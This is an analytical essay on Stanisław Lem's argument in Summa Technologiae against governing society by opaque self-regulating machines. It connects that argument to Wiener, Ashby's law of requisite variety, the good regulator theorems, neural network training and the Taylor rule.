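# Stanisław Lem on black-box regulators of society and government by machines no one understands

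## Lem's thought experiment and the cybernetics behind it

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem asked what would follow if a society handed first its factories and then its whole economy to self-correcting machines that nobody, including their builders, understood. He thought that engineers could probably build such machines but that no society should let them rule, and he called the mechanical regulation of social systems "possible yet undesirable". This verdict comes late, after many pages on how the machines might work, so a reader who stops before it could take him for an enthusiast.

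Lem (1921–2006) grew up in a Jewish family in Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine. He survived the German occupation on false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder. In 1945 he moved to Kraków, where he studied medicine but skipped his final examinations to avoid becoming an army doctor. The state censors held up his first novel for years, which helped to turn him towards science fiction, a genre they watched less closely. Readers abroad know him mainly for the novel *Solaris* (1961). *Summa Technologiae*, published in 1964 by Wydawnictwo Literackie in Kraków, is a long philosophical treatise on technologies that did not yet exist. Its title plays on the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas. English readers had only fragments until 2013, when the University of Minnesota Press published Joanna Zylinska's full translation. The argument about ruling machines fills a few sections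 of the fourth chapter, "Intelectronics", a word Lem coined for roughly what is now called artificial intelligence.

### Feedback, regulators, homeostats and black boxes

The chapter rests on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). Reviewing the book in *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine* (1949), the mathematician John von Neumann traced the name to the Greek word for a governor and connected it with the governor of the steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed steady. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) notes that the French physicist Ampère had used the word in 1834 for the science of government, and that Wiener did not know this. *Excerpts from Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2019) places the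 field's popularity between the end of the 1940s and the mid-1960s, so Lem was writing near the end of that period. He had already written a book on the subject, *Dialogues* (1957).

In feedback, a system receives information about the results of its actions and adjusts what it does next. Someone in a shower, for example, turns the tap, feels the water and turns the tap again. A regulator is the part of a system that responds to disturbances to keep chosen quantities within limits. In a heated room, the thermostat is a regulator. When somebody opens a window and the temperature drops, it switches on the boiler. It needs only a temperature reading to keep the room warm, and has no information about the window. Much of Lem's later worry grows out of the fact that a regulator can work without information about the cause of a disturbance.

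A homeostat is a system that restores its own equilibrium after a disturbance, as the human body does when it sweats in the heat and shivers in the cold. Lem extends the word to any self-regulating machine, organism or society. Unlike a thermostat, some of his homeostats can change their own rules. His model for these is the brain, which he calls a "second-order regulator" that alters the plan of action through learning, in a passage quoted in a Gizmodo article on the book.

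A black box is a device known only by the relation between its inputs and outputs. A lift is a black box to most passengers, who press a button and arrive at a floor, but its engineers know how it works. Lem stresses that although no single person understands every device a modern civilisation uses, society as a whole does, because someone knows the design of each one. Cybernetics could change this by producing machines whose structure no member of society understands. The designer would know that such a machine performs the required regulation, but not how it does so.

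### Governing machines before Lem

The idea of putting such a device in charge of a state is almost as old as cybernetics. *Cybernetics* appeared in Paris and the United States on 22 October 1948. On 28 December, *Le Monde* carried a review by Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), a Dominican friar and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic and the epistemology of science. Triclot points out that when Dubarle wrote, hardly any machine that would now count as a computer existed anywhere, and certainly none in France.

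Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine. It would collect information, on production and the market for instance, and use the average psychology of human beings to work out how a situation would most probably develop. Human affairs yield only probabilities, but he did not think this ruled the machine out, since anti-aircraft predictors already estimated the most probable position of a pilot who knew he was under fire. He looked to von Neumann's mathematical theory of games, and to the prospect of chess-playing machines, for a way to choose the best decision. If government is a game with many players, a state that owned the machine would be the best-informed player at every level. It could offer everyone else a choice between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using violence.

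He then raised a difficulty that is still serious. The rules of the human game are incomplete and change over time, partly because the players react to the results. His example was the opinion polls that failed to predict President Truman's victory in 1948. As far as he could judge, prediction would be stable only if most players were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit them, or were willing, for the sake of stability, to leave their decisions to a privileged few. He thought the result might be a world state that used deliberate injustice to produce statistical happiness, "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". Within two years he was less alarmed. Triclot quotes him as saying in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for scientifically effective government had scarcely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

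Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). *Règne machinal* (2021), in which the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted the article, shows that Dubarle had named both economic phenomena and public opinion as things a machine might conduct rationally. Wiener's English translation of that sentence keeps public opinion but omits the economy, which Lem would take up.

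Wiener praised the review but disagreed about where the danger lay. He feared the people who might use the governing machine to increase their control over everybody else, and leaders who might govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had conceived them. He did not fear that the machine would rule on its own, because it was far too crude to show even a thousandth of the purposive independence of a human being. He added that both sides of the Cold War already had a governing machine in a sense, because they made policy mechanically.

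The same chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* contains a warning that is in some tension with this reassurance. Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, while one that can learn will not necessarily decide as people would have. By 1960 he had gone further, arguing in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine's behaviour, but perhaps only long after the machine had acted.

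Lem's view is closer to Wiener's later one. He dismisses the revolt of the machines as an old satanic myth retold in technical terms. In his example, the harm comes from a regulator carrying out the task its builders gave it, and does not depend on a tyrant controlling it.

### The information barrier

Lem explains why a civilisation would want such machines by starting with the growth of science. He treats science as a communication channel between civilisation and the world, and any channel has a limited capacity. For three centuries society had widened the channel by recruiting more scientists. They produced more information and more questions, which called for still more scientists in a self-amplifying feedback loop. This growth has to stop when there are no more people to recruit, a point Lem calls the "information barrier", or "megabyte bomb".

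By his figures, returns were already falling, because the number of scientists doubles every ten years and the number of discoveries only every thirty. Over thirty years, the number of scientists grows eightfold while discoveries double, so discoveries per scientist fall to a quarter of what they were. In general, the number of discoveries grows as the cube root of the number of scientists.

Some of his other numbers are inconsistent. He reports about one hundred thousand scientific journals, doubling every fifteen years, and expects a million by 2000, but at that rate there would have been a little over half a million. He also says that in about fifty years every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist. Five doublings in that time would multiply the number of scientists by thirty-two, so about three in every hundred people, including infants, would already have had to be scientists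 in 1964. These errors affect when the barrier arrives more than whether it exists, since no profession can keep doubling within a finite population. Lem expected the curve to bend in thirty to seventy years, between 1994 and 2034.

Lem cares more about what happens at the barrier than about when it comes. A civilisation short of researchers must decide which lines of research to drop, and nobody can tell beforehand which of them would have produced results. He compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. A buyer must take every ticket to be sure of all the prizes, and could win nothing with half of them. He thinks artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number cannot grow for ever either. Escaping it would need a new way of gaining knowledge, and one candidate was the "intelligence amplifier", a machine that would do for the mind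 what a crane does for the arm.

The barrier is an argument for machines that find things out, but it does not by itself show that anyone needs machines that run things. To argue for those, Lem adds the premise that only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system. He also observes that engineers of his time were paying less attention to the intelligence amplifier than to a control system for industry, the "brain" of an automatic factory. The builders of either device would have to make something more capable than any plan they could write down for it. Lem is inconsistent about how seriously to take these ideas. He opens the chapter by promising predictions based on well-researched facts, but some pages later he calls everything he is about to discuss, apart from the bend in the curve, "pure fiction".

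### The argument in six steps

Lem does not number the steps of his argument, and he interrupts it with digressions on morality and the history of science. The argument, in order and without the digressions, runs as follows.

1. Engineers can build a machine without understanding it. They need to check only that its outputs suit its inputs, and nobody has to know the mathematical function that connects the two.
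2. A society is so complex that only a regulator of great complexity could manage it. (The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had given the general principle a mathematical form, the law of requisite variety.) No one will be able to say in advance what such a regulator will do, and even in the same situation it may act differently the second time.
3. Regulators of single firms will make moral decisions whether or not anyone intends it, by dismissing workers, for example, or bankrupting competitors. The obvious remedy is a higher machine that imposes rules on them all. Lem names this machine the Economic Ruler, and rule by such machines electrocracy.
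4. The economic ruler always acts on partial knowledge. It looks for statistical correlations and uses the ones that keep the economy stable, with no information about the causes behind them. It can therefore do grave harm without anyone, itself included, registering the harm.
5. Human supervisors will not reliably prevent this. Lem gives the machine an advisory body, a panel of people who review its plans, and a safety brake with which they can halt them. The panel can stop a plan that is plainly outrageous. In most cases its members will not know whether to brake, and if they brake too often the machine no longer regulates anything.
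6. A machine regulator of society tends towards cryptocracy, rule by measures hidden from the governed. People also want to choose what kind of system they live in and what it should aim at, and their aims change. Machines should therefore help them to study society and to solve particular tasks, while decisions stay "in human hands".

Some of the steps can hold even if others fail. Someone who expects engineers to learn to understand the inner workings of complex machines will doubt the second step and expect more of the advisory body than Lem did. The competing firms in the third step could ruin one another even if every regulator were transparent. The sixth step depends least on facts about engineering, because a society could lose the choice of its own goals to a machine even if all the machine's calculations were public.

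The first step requires the most from engineering. Lem argues that it is possible because human beings are themselves black boxes, able to jump a ditch without knowing how their nerves and muscles do it. But evolution took billions of years to produce them, and Lem says he does not know how engineers could even begin to do the same in a reasonable time.

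## Building a machine without understanding it

Lem took the black box from W. Ross Ashby, who had turned a problem in electrical engineering into a general method in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In one of Ashby's examples, a secret, sealed bomb-sight has broken down, and engineers must decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. *Darkening the Black Box* (Glanville, 2017) traces the idea back to a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, but credits Ashby with making it prominent in cybernetics. Ashby's method is mainly for studying a box that already exists, while Lem wanted to know how to make one, which is harder.

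### Ashby's black-box method

The experimenter begins by choosing which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch. He sets the inputs, records the outputs, and repeats this with new settings. While he knows nothing about the box, throwing a die to choose the next setting is as good as any other plan. Once his list is long enough, he groups the results by setting and checks whether the same setting always led to the same result. If it did, he has a rule for predicting what the box will do. If not, he can look for a variable he has missed, as a chemist may find that traces of chloride explain an erratic reaction, or he can give up on single results and predict averages.

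The list contains everything he can learn about the box, but he can never identify a single mechanism from it. Ashby describes a heavy wheel that a spring turns in a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit made of a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With suitable values, the two give identical outputs for any sequence of inputs, so nobody who sees only the dials can tell them apart. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes a passage in which Lem imagined a similar case, a giant gramophone that holds a hundred trillion recorded answers and replies to questions without understanding anything.

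The list also falls short very quickly. Suppose a box has eight switches, each on or off, and one lamp that depends only on the present position of the switches. The switches have 2^8 = 256 settings. A complete rule must specify whether the lamp is on for each setting, so there are 2^256 possible rules, or about 10^77. (By Ashby's own rough count, the visible universe contains about 10^73 atoms.) Each new setting the experimenter tries halves the number of rules that fit. After 200 settings, 56 remain untested, and 2^56 rules, about 72 quadrillion, still fit. For any untested setting, the lamp is on under exactly half of those rules, so from the 200 observations alone he can predict the 201st no better than by guessing.

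He has to assume something about the box to get further. If he knows that the lamp copies one of the eight switches, only eight rules are possible, and three well-chosen settings will identify the right one. If the box has a memory, even all 256 settings are not enough, because the lamp may also depend on earlier settings. Ashby imagines two observers quarrelling over such a box. One can see an inner part and predicts the box's behaviour from its present state. The other cannot see that part, finds the box erratic until he takes earlier inputs into account, and concludes that it has a memory. Ashby sides with neither, since they are describing different sets of variables.

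Lem's builder can check the outputs only for the inputs he tries. He could test the eight-switch box completely in an afternoon, but a box with 250 switches has more settings than the universe has atoms, by Ashby's figure. A builder may well be able to make such a machine without understanding it, but to be confident about what it will do in a situation he has not tested, he needs to know something besides a list of inputs and outputs.

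### Ponds and chemical solutions as regulators

In the 1950s two British cyberneticists, Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask, tried to find ready-made black boxes in nature. Beer, who worked on industrial management, sorted systems by how fully anyone could describe them. Simple systems and some complicated ones can be described fully, but he called a brain, a company or a national economy "exceedingly complex", meaning that nobody can describe it completely. *The science of the unknowable* (Pickering, 2004) interprets all of Beer's projects as attempts to build systems that adapt to surroundings they cannot fully control. In a lecture, Pickering (2010) described Beer's cybernetics as a science of getting along with systems that people can never fully understand.

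Nobody can design an exceedingly complex regulator part by part, but a pond is already exceedingly complex and keeps itself in balance. Beer hoped to connect a colony of organisms to a human problem so that the colony would solve the problem by restoring its own balance. He first fed iron filings to water fleas (*Daphnia*) so that he could act on them with magnetic fields and measure the changes in the colony's electrical properties. Excess magnetic material in the water disrupted the fleas' behaviour. He then tried *Euglena*, single-celled organisms that respond to light.

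Beer's last attempt used pond life. Interconnected (2014), a personal blog, describes a tank in his house with water, weeds, insects, micro-organisms and a leech from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey. Lights in the water were meant to carry information from a factory, and photocells measured the cloudiness of the water as the output. According to the blog, the system did not work. *Cybernetic dreams*, an online essay, says the problem was always how to devise inputs and outputs for these systems.

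Even with good connections, the pond would have had no reason to prefer a well-run factory to a badly run one. According to an article on the website Metanexus, Beer and Pask planned to have a human manager train the system by watching it and somehow reinforcing the moves he approved of. Once it performed acceptably, he would withdraw and leave the factory to the pond, or to the electrochemical threads that Pask worked with. The plan was weak because no one knew what would count as a reward for a pond. In *Beyond design*, his essay on these experiments, Pickering admires them as engineering that does not seek to dominate nature through knowledge, but they failed as regulators of factories.

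Lem had heard of such work. In his version, somebody pours powdered iron into a small aquarium of ciliates, single-celled animals that swallow it with their food. A magnetic field outside the aquarium is then the input, and the ciliates' movements are the output. "It has been done!" he adds, without saying by whom. The nearest match is Beer's trial with *Daphnia*, small crustaceans, so Lem may have had a garbled account of it. He also mentions passing a current through chemical solutions, and cites Pask. The current makes substances precipitate, which changes the solution's conductivity and therefore the current itself.

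Lem admits that none of these trials had led to a breakthrough, that many cyberneticists preferred to stay with electronic parts, and that he did not know how anyone could use the ciliates. The trials support the limited point that people can assemble something with inputs and outputs from parts they do not understand. But nothing in the aquarium regulates anything for anyone, and the hard part of building a regulator is turning whatever behaviour it has into the behaviour the builder wants.

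### The intelligence amplifier

Lem's main example of a machine that has to exceed its builder's plans is the intelligence amplifier, an idea he credits to Ashby. Ashby started from the crane, whose driver only moves a control handle while the engine supplies the power to lift the load. He argued that people can amplify choices in the same way. Suppose someone has to correct the temperature of a water bath a hundred times a day, which means choosing between heating and cooling 36,500 times a year. If he can design a thermostat by making about 1,000 choices of the same size, the thermostat will then make those 36,500 choices for him, about thirty-six times as many as he made to design it.

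A thermostat makes more choices than its builder had to make, but Lem wanted a machine that was also more intelligent than its builder. He notes that the average score on intelligence tests lies between 100 and 110 and that hardly anyone exceeds 190. If a machine multiplied intelligence as industrial machines multiply muscle, about a hundredfold, it would have an IQ of 10,000. This figure can mean only "far beyond any human being", because an IQ score compares a person with the rest of a population. On the usual scale, where 15 points make one standard deviation, 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average.

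Lem compares building an intelligence amplifier to lifting oneself by one's own hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's feet, because any plan the builder wrote out would limit the machine's intelligence. He proposes treating the amplifier as a black box and caring only about its results (p. 94 of the 2013 University of Minnesota Press edition).

Lem then compares how two engineers would cross a ditch. The conventional engineer will not jump until he has measured gravity and the strength of his own muscles and worked out how his cerebellum controls his movements. The cybernetic engineer just jumps, and if he lands on the other side he has solved the problem. His brain has done the equivalent of a great deal of mathematics, but he could not write it down, because that would mean translating nerve impulses into symbols, which is a job for different parts of the brain. Lem wants the amplifier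 to skip this translation too and go straight from question to answer. His other example is the centipede in a children's rhyme. Someone asks it how it remembers which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth, and it thinks so hard that it can no longer walk and starves.

Both examples are about using a skill, so they are weaker evidence about building one. The jumper did not build his own nervous system, and it adjusted while he kept falling over in early childhood. Failing to clear a ditch also does him little harm, since he usually just gets wet. Lem concedes the first point and replies that engineers will have to look everywhere for suitable regulators, including biochemistry, living cells and solid materials. Later in the chapter, he also argues that Ashby's amplifier could not replace a scientist. It could choose among far more options than a person can, but it could not guess that there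 is an option nobody has thought of.

Lem is inconsistent about how ignorant the builder must be. When he introduces the black box, he says that the designer will not know its mathematical function, mainly because he will not need to. A few pages later, he says of the economic ruler's function that "no one can know it". A society could correct the first kind of ignorance by investigating, but not the second. Lem moves from the first to the second through a claim about algorithms.

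### Training compared with design

Lem writes that "a 'black box' cannot be programmed with an algorithm," by which he means a ready-made program that predicts everything. For example, an engineer designs a bridge on paper before building it in steel, and the design is his algorithm. Lem accepts that a brain or a society also acts in a determined way, but he thinks such systems have no algorithm because they may act differently when they meet the same situation twice.

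Artificial neural networks are a good test of this claim. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. One of the earliest was the perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. To train it, someone shows it an example. If its answer is right, nothing changes. If it stays off when it should be on, the training rule slightly raises the weight of every active input and lowers the threshold. If it comes on when it should be off, the rule does the reverse.

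Modern networks have many layers and often billions of weights, but the principle is similar. For each weight *w*, a computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error *E* on the training examples. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. People choose the network's layout, the examples, the measure of error and this rule, but they do not choose the final weights or write instructions for recognising a face. Engineers can therefore build a capable machine without first writing down what it will do, as Lem's argument requires.

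Training also supplies the kind of assumption that the experimenter with the eight switches lacked. A single perceptron with eight inputs can produce only about 2^44 of the 2^256 possible rules. After 200 observations it therefore has far fewer ways to fill in the other 56 settings, and if it can produce the true rule, its predictions will often be right. But no single perceptron can produce the rule that the lamp comes on whenever an odd number of switches are on. If that is the true rule, the perceptron will still give an answer for every setting, and many of the answers will be wrong. Larger networks can produce this rule and many others, but they too have to extrapolate from their examples, and a good record on the examples does not guarantee good behaviour in other cases.

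Taken literally, Lem's claim is false. The training rule is an algorithm even in his strict sense. So is the operation of a finished network, a fixed series of simple calculations that a patient person could do by hand. But people usually lack a shorter account that would let them predict the network's behaviour without running it. Lem's definition uses the word "algorithm" both for a complete list of steps and for advance knowledge of where the steps lead. A bridge-builder normally has both, while the builder of a neural network has only the list.

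His argument from repetition has a similar flaw. A machine that learns may act differently the second time because it has changed in the meantime, like Ashby's box with a memory. But engineers can stop the training, copy the weights and return the network to the same state as often as they like, provided they also repeat any random numbers it uses, which nobody can do with a pond or a society. A network is also not a black box in the original sense. Glanville holds that a black box cannot be opened and that the observer can judge the pattern he finds only by whether it works, not by whether it is true. The owner of a network can read every weight in it. Working out what the weights mean is difficult, but researchers have had some success.

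Even in mathematics, where Lem least expected it, people can have every step of an algorithm without understanding the result. He counts formal proofs as algorithms and says that a mathematician's algorithm never lets him down. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, discusses a proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. Some ten thousand software agents produced it in eighty-eight hours. It came with 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a 166-page text that, as far as Gamburd knew, no one had read in full. He predicts that such systems will go on to produce proofs that nobody can follow, because their training mainly rewards proofs for passing the checker, not for being understandable. He allows that people can presumably still read the 166 pages, but the case already shows that a complete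 algorithm in Lem's sense can exist before anyone understands why its result is true.

Later in the same chapter, Lem comes close to correcting his blunter claim about black boxes, but he leaves it as it was. He complains that the literature is confused because "algorithm" can mean either an instruction that stays fixed or one that feedback rewrites while it runs. He thinks the choice between these meanings is partly arbitrary, like the decision to call a virus dead when it is a crystal and alive when it is inside a cell. As part of this discussion, he describes the perceptron on page 142 as learning to recognise letters and digits through "a relatively simple algorithm", which fairly summarises how a short rule can produce behaviour that nobody wrote.

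Brown finds Lem's interest in perceptrons astounding for 1964 and argues that he anticipated deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. But Lem must have revised at least part of this material after the first edition, because the section on perceptrons cites a journal article of 1966 and the book's conclusion is dated August 1966. The machines he described also already existed, though many people would have bet on others. He thought, correctly, that devices which work "more or less" well were a better model of the mind than devices which follow strict logic, and that perceptrons were an important step towards machines that read text.

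Lem was less successful in guessing how engineers would build such machines. In the book's conclusion he preferred chromosomes to brains as a model for future machines, and he feared that artificial evolution would take at least hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers now train networks with a rule that calculates which way to move each weight, whereas evolution in Lem's sense tries random changes and keeps what survives. This is one reason training takes weeks or months. It also runs on digital electronics, without colloids or living cells.

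## Must a society's regulator exceed its builders' understanding?

Lem thinks a machine fit to run an economy would have to be beyond anyone's understanding. He never sets out his reasoning in one place, so what follows is a rough reconstruction.

1. A society is a very complex system.
2. "Only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system."
3. So the regulator of a society must be very complex.
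4. Very complex systems have no algorithm. Nobody can predict all their later steps, because they may act differently when the same situation returns.
5. So nobody can know the algorithm of a society's regulator.

The conclusion follows only if "very complex" means the same thing throughout. In the premise about coping, it has to mean that the regulator can respond in very many ways, because that is the claim cybernetic theory supports. But the premise about algorithms is about a regulator with no description short enough for people to use. These meanings differ, since a machine that can respond in a billion ways can still have a one-line description.

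The argument is meant to support Lem's strong claim that nobody can understand the machine, not his weak claim that nobody will need to. Between the two claims, Lem adds that nobody knows the inner states of a black box "by definition". This cannot settle whether people could understand a real regulator of an economy, because such a regulator may not fit the definition.

The weak claim is plausible, because understanding a machine takes time and money, and an owner whose machine works has little reason to spend either. It would also be worrying enough. The strong claim needs more support.

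### The law of requisite variety

The premise about coping is a loose version of the law of requisite variety, which Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Variety is the number of distinguishable states a system can take. It is often counted in bits, where *n* bits stand for 2^n states, so eight on-off switches have a variety of 256 states, or 8 bits.

In Ashby's setting, a disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. He assumes that if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ. It follows that

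number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose a society faces 2^30 possible disturbances, about a billion, and its regulator has 2^20 possible responses, about a million. However the regulator assigns its responses, it must use at least one of them for 2^10 = 1,024 or more disturbances. By Ashby's assumption, those disturbances lead to at least 1,024 different outcomes. To hold the society to a single outcome, the regulator would need 2^30 responses.

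The same law in bits is

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

Here H is entropy, the American mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of uncertainty. It equals the variety in bits when all states are equally likely, and is smaller when some are likelier than others. If the billion disturbances are equally likely, at least 30 − 20 = 10 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain. The bound holds because anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out which disturbance occurred, so the two together must carry at least as much information as the disturbance. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected the law with Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

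Ashby's assumption often fails in practice, because many systems absorb disturbances without help. Thick walls keep a house warm through small changes in the weather. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and gives the example of a bacterium, which finds food and avoids many kinds of poison just by increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. The entry treats this as an objection to Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety. The example does not refute the inequality, though, because swimming away has the same outcome whichever of a hundred poisons the bacterium meets.

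An economy may be similar in some respects. If all that matters is whether the shops have bread, then a bad harvest, a dock strike and a mill fire may call for the same response, releasing grain from the stores. The number of responses a regulator needs therefore depends on which outcomes its owners want to distinguish.

The regulator also needs information to choose the right response. A second entry on the same site, *Law of Requisite Variety*, credits the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby with reading the law to mean that the available information limits how much appropriate selection is possible. Suppose the regulator with a million responses has only one 32-position gauge. If it always gives the same response to the same reading, it will use at most 32 responses, and at least 2^25 outcomes, about 34 million, will remain. Choosing at random among the other responses would not help. Since Lem's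 economic ruler always acts on partial knowledge, this limit could matter more than the number of responses it has.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, returned to the question of what a regulator has to know. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system that takes various states with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to each state, perhaps partly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. They called regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible.

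Conant and Ashby's proof starts from a regulator that is already as successful as it can be. Suppose it sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Using one response slightly more often and the other slightly less would make one outcome more common and the other rarer. In at least one direction, this change would make the probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator could not be more successful. So all the responses that a best regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. The result is a table with one response for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulator a model of the system.

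Lem says that the economic ruler works "in a probabilistic manner" and need not behave in the same way twice. In the setting of Conant and Ashby's proof, however, a regulator never does worse by always responding to the same state in the same way. That setting leaves out people who react to the regulator. If a tax office always audited the same kind of return, everyone else would learn that they could cheat safely, so the office has a good reason to choose at random. But anybody can still understand a random rule such as "audit one return in twenty, chosen at random".

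The paper's title overstates the theorem. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators may do just as well without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that even the simplest regulator's table may list the same response for every state. For example, a shut valve keeps the water in a sealed tank at a constant level whatever the pressure in the supply pipe. The valve is a perfect regulator by this standard, but studying it would reveal nothing about the pressure. Entropy also measures only how constant the outcomes are, not whether they are good, so a machine that bankrupted every firm every year would count as completely successful.

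However, a regulator without information about causes can correct a problem only after it has occurred. A thermostat, for example, reacts only after the room has cooled, and Conant and Ashby regard this kind of regulation as inferior for that reason. Their example of a better kind is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body produces heat before its blood has cooled, so a thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling. An economic regulator that worked like the thermostat would start to deal with unemployment only after people had lost their jobs.

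### Later theorems about regulators and their models

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator, but only by changing the meaning of "model". In the paper, an agent and its environment affect each other in discrete, deterministic steps, and an observer decides which of their joint states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good states that the two never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can occur with it in this set, and can then treat the list as what the agent "believes" about the environment.

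Virgo and colleagues prove that these lists change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. After each action and sensor reading, the new list contains every possibility that the old list, the action and the reading leave open. But the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and they can be trivial. By this definition, even a doorstop has a model of its surroundings. It has only one internal state, so it has a single, unchanging belief that everything is in one of the acceptable states. A detective who rules out suspects as clues come in has a nontrivial model. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone who designs a regulator must build a model. Their doorstop also counts against the simplest reading of Lem's premise, since its surroundings can be arbitrarily complicated.

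Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind demand much more of the agent. It has to carry out tasks with many steps, in an environment with a finite number of fully visible situations and laws that do not change. They define a world model as estimates of how likely each action in each situation is to lead to each possible next situation. They prove that anyone can work out such a model just by giving a capable agent tasks and watching what it chooses.

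Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate, and an experimenter wants to know how often. He gives an agent a choice between two tasks, each with a hundred pulls of the lever. In one, the gate must open at most 40 times, and in the other it must open more than 40 times. A competent agent will choose the task that is more likely to succeed. The experimenter repeats the offer with higher and lower numbers until he finds where the agent switches. If it switches at about 60, the gate opens on roughly 60 percent of pulls.

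Let *p* be the true probability, *n* the number of steps in the longest tasks the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error of the estimate is then at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *p* is one half and the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.075 for tasks of 101 steps and at most 0.0075 for tasks of 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 situations and five actions. These agents failed completely at some tasks, so the guarantee did not apply to them, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer tasks. By contrast, an agent that aims only at the next step can behave perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

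*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random, although estimates from the latter are less accurate.

An economic ruler that planned years ahead would be much more like these agents than like a doorstop. If the theorems applied to it, its builders could find out what it had learned about the economy by questioning it as a black box. That would weaken Lem's claim that no one can know how it works. But the builders might not be able to use the answer. The artificial world with 20 situations and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate. A society described by thirty yes-or-no facts has 2^30 situations, and so 2^60 probabilities for each action, about a billion billion. These probabilities also change as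 people learn. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's choices contain a world model, not how, or whether, the agent uses it to decide. The builders could therefore recover the whole model and still not know why the machine closed a particular factory.

### Many responses and a short description

None of these results shows that a regulator with great variety must be hard to understand. Suppose the billion disturbances in the earlier example are numbered from 0 to 2^30 − 1, and each raises some quantity by its own number. The regulator can lower the quantity by any number in the same range, and it needs all 2^30 responses to keep the quantity at zero. It therefore has as much variety as the law could require, but the rule "subtract whatever the disturbance added" describes it completely.

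If the right response to each disturbance is unrelated to the right response to any other, the regulator needs a table with 2^30 entries of 30 bits each, or about four gigabytes. Almost none of these tables has a much shorter description, because there are far more tables than short descriptions. A person who read one entry a second, day and night, would take 34 years to finish. This regulator has the same variety as the one that subtracts, but its shortest complete description is usually far longer. The length of that description is a measure of complexity that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and others developed in the 1960s.

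Lem therefore also has to assume that no short description of society is good enough to regulate it by. Some of his own endnotes make this harder to assume. In one, he points out that people telling the time can ignore the metal fatigue and corrosion that go on inside every clock. The brain does not keep track of its own atoms either, and could not act if it did. He describes science as finding the variables that matter and ignoring the rest. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point about machines, whose models need to capture only the properties relevant to their purpose.

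In another endnote, Lem imagines a Martian who watches traffic on Earth and treats it as a liquid. One driver turns back because he has left his briefcase at home, and another stops because his engine is overheating. The Martian doesn't know these reasons, but could still soundly advise widening the roads. Lem adds that someone who knew them could do much better, for instance by having the cars checked in advance. Some purposes need only a short description, but more ambitious purposes need more detail.

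Economists have in fact written one-line regulators for part of an economy. In 1993 the American economist John Taylor proposed a rule for the interest rate that a central bank should set:

interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

All the figures are percentages, and the output gap is how far production is above its long-run trend. If inflation is 4 percent and production is 1 percent above trend, the rule gives an interest rate of 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5 percent. The rule matched quite well what the American central bank had done over the previous few years. Central banks do not follow it mechanically, and it uses only a few economy-wide quantities, but it shows that a useful regulator of something as complicated as an economy can be written on one line.

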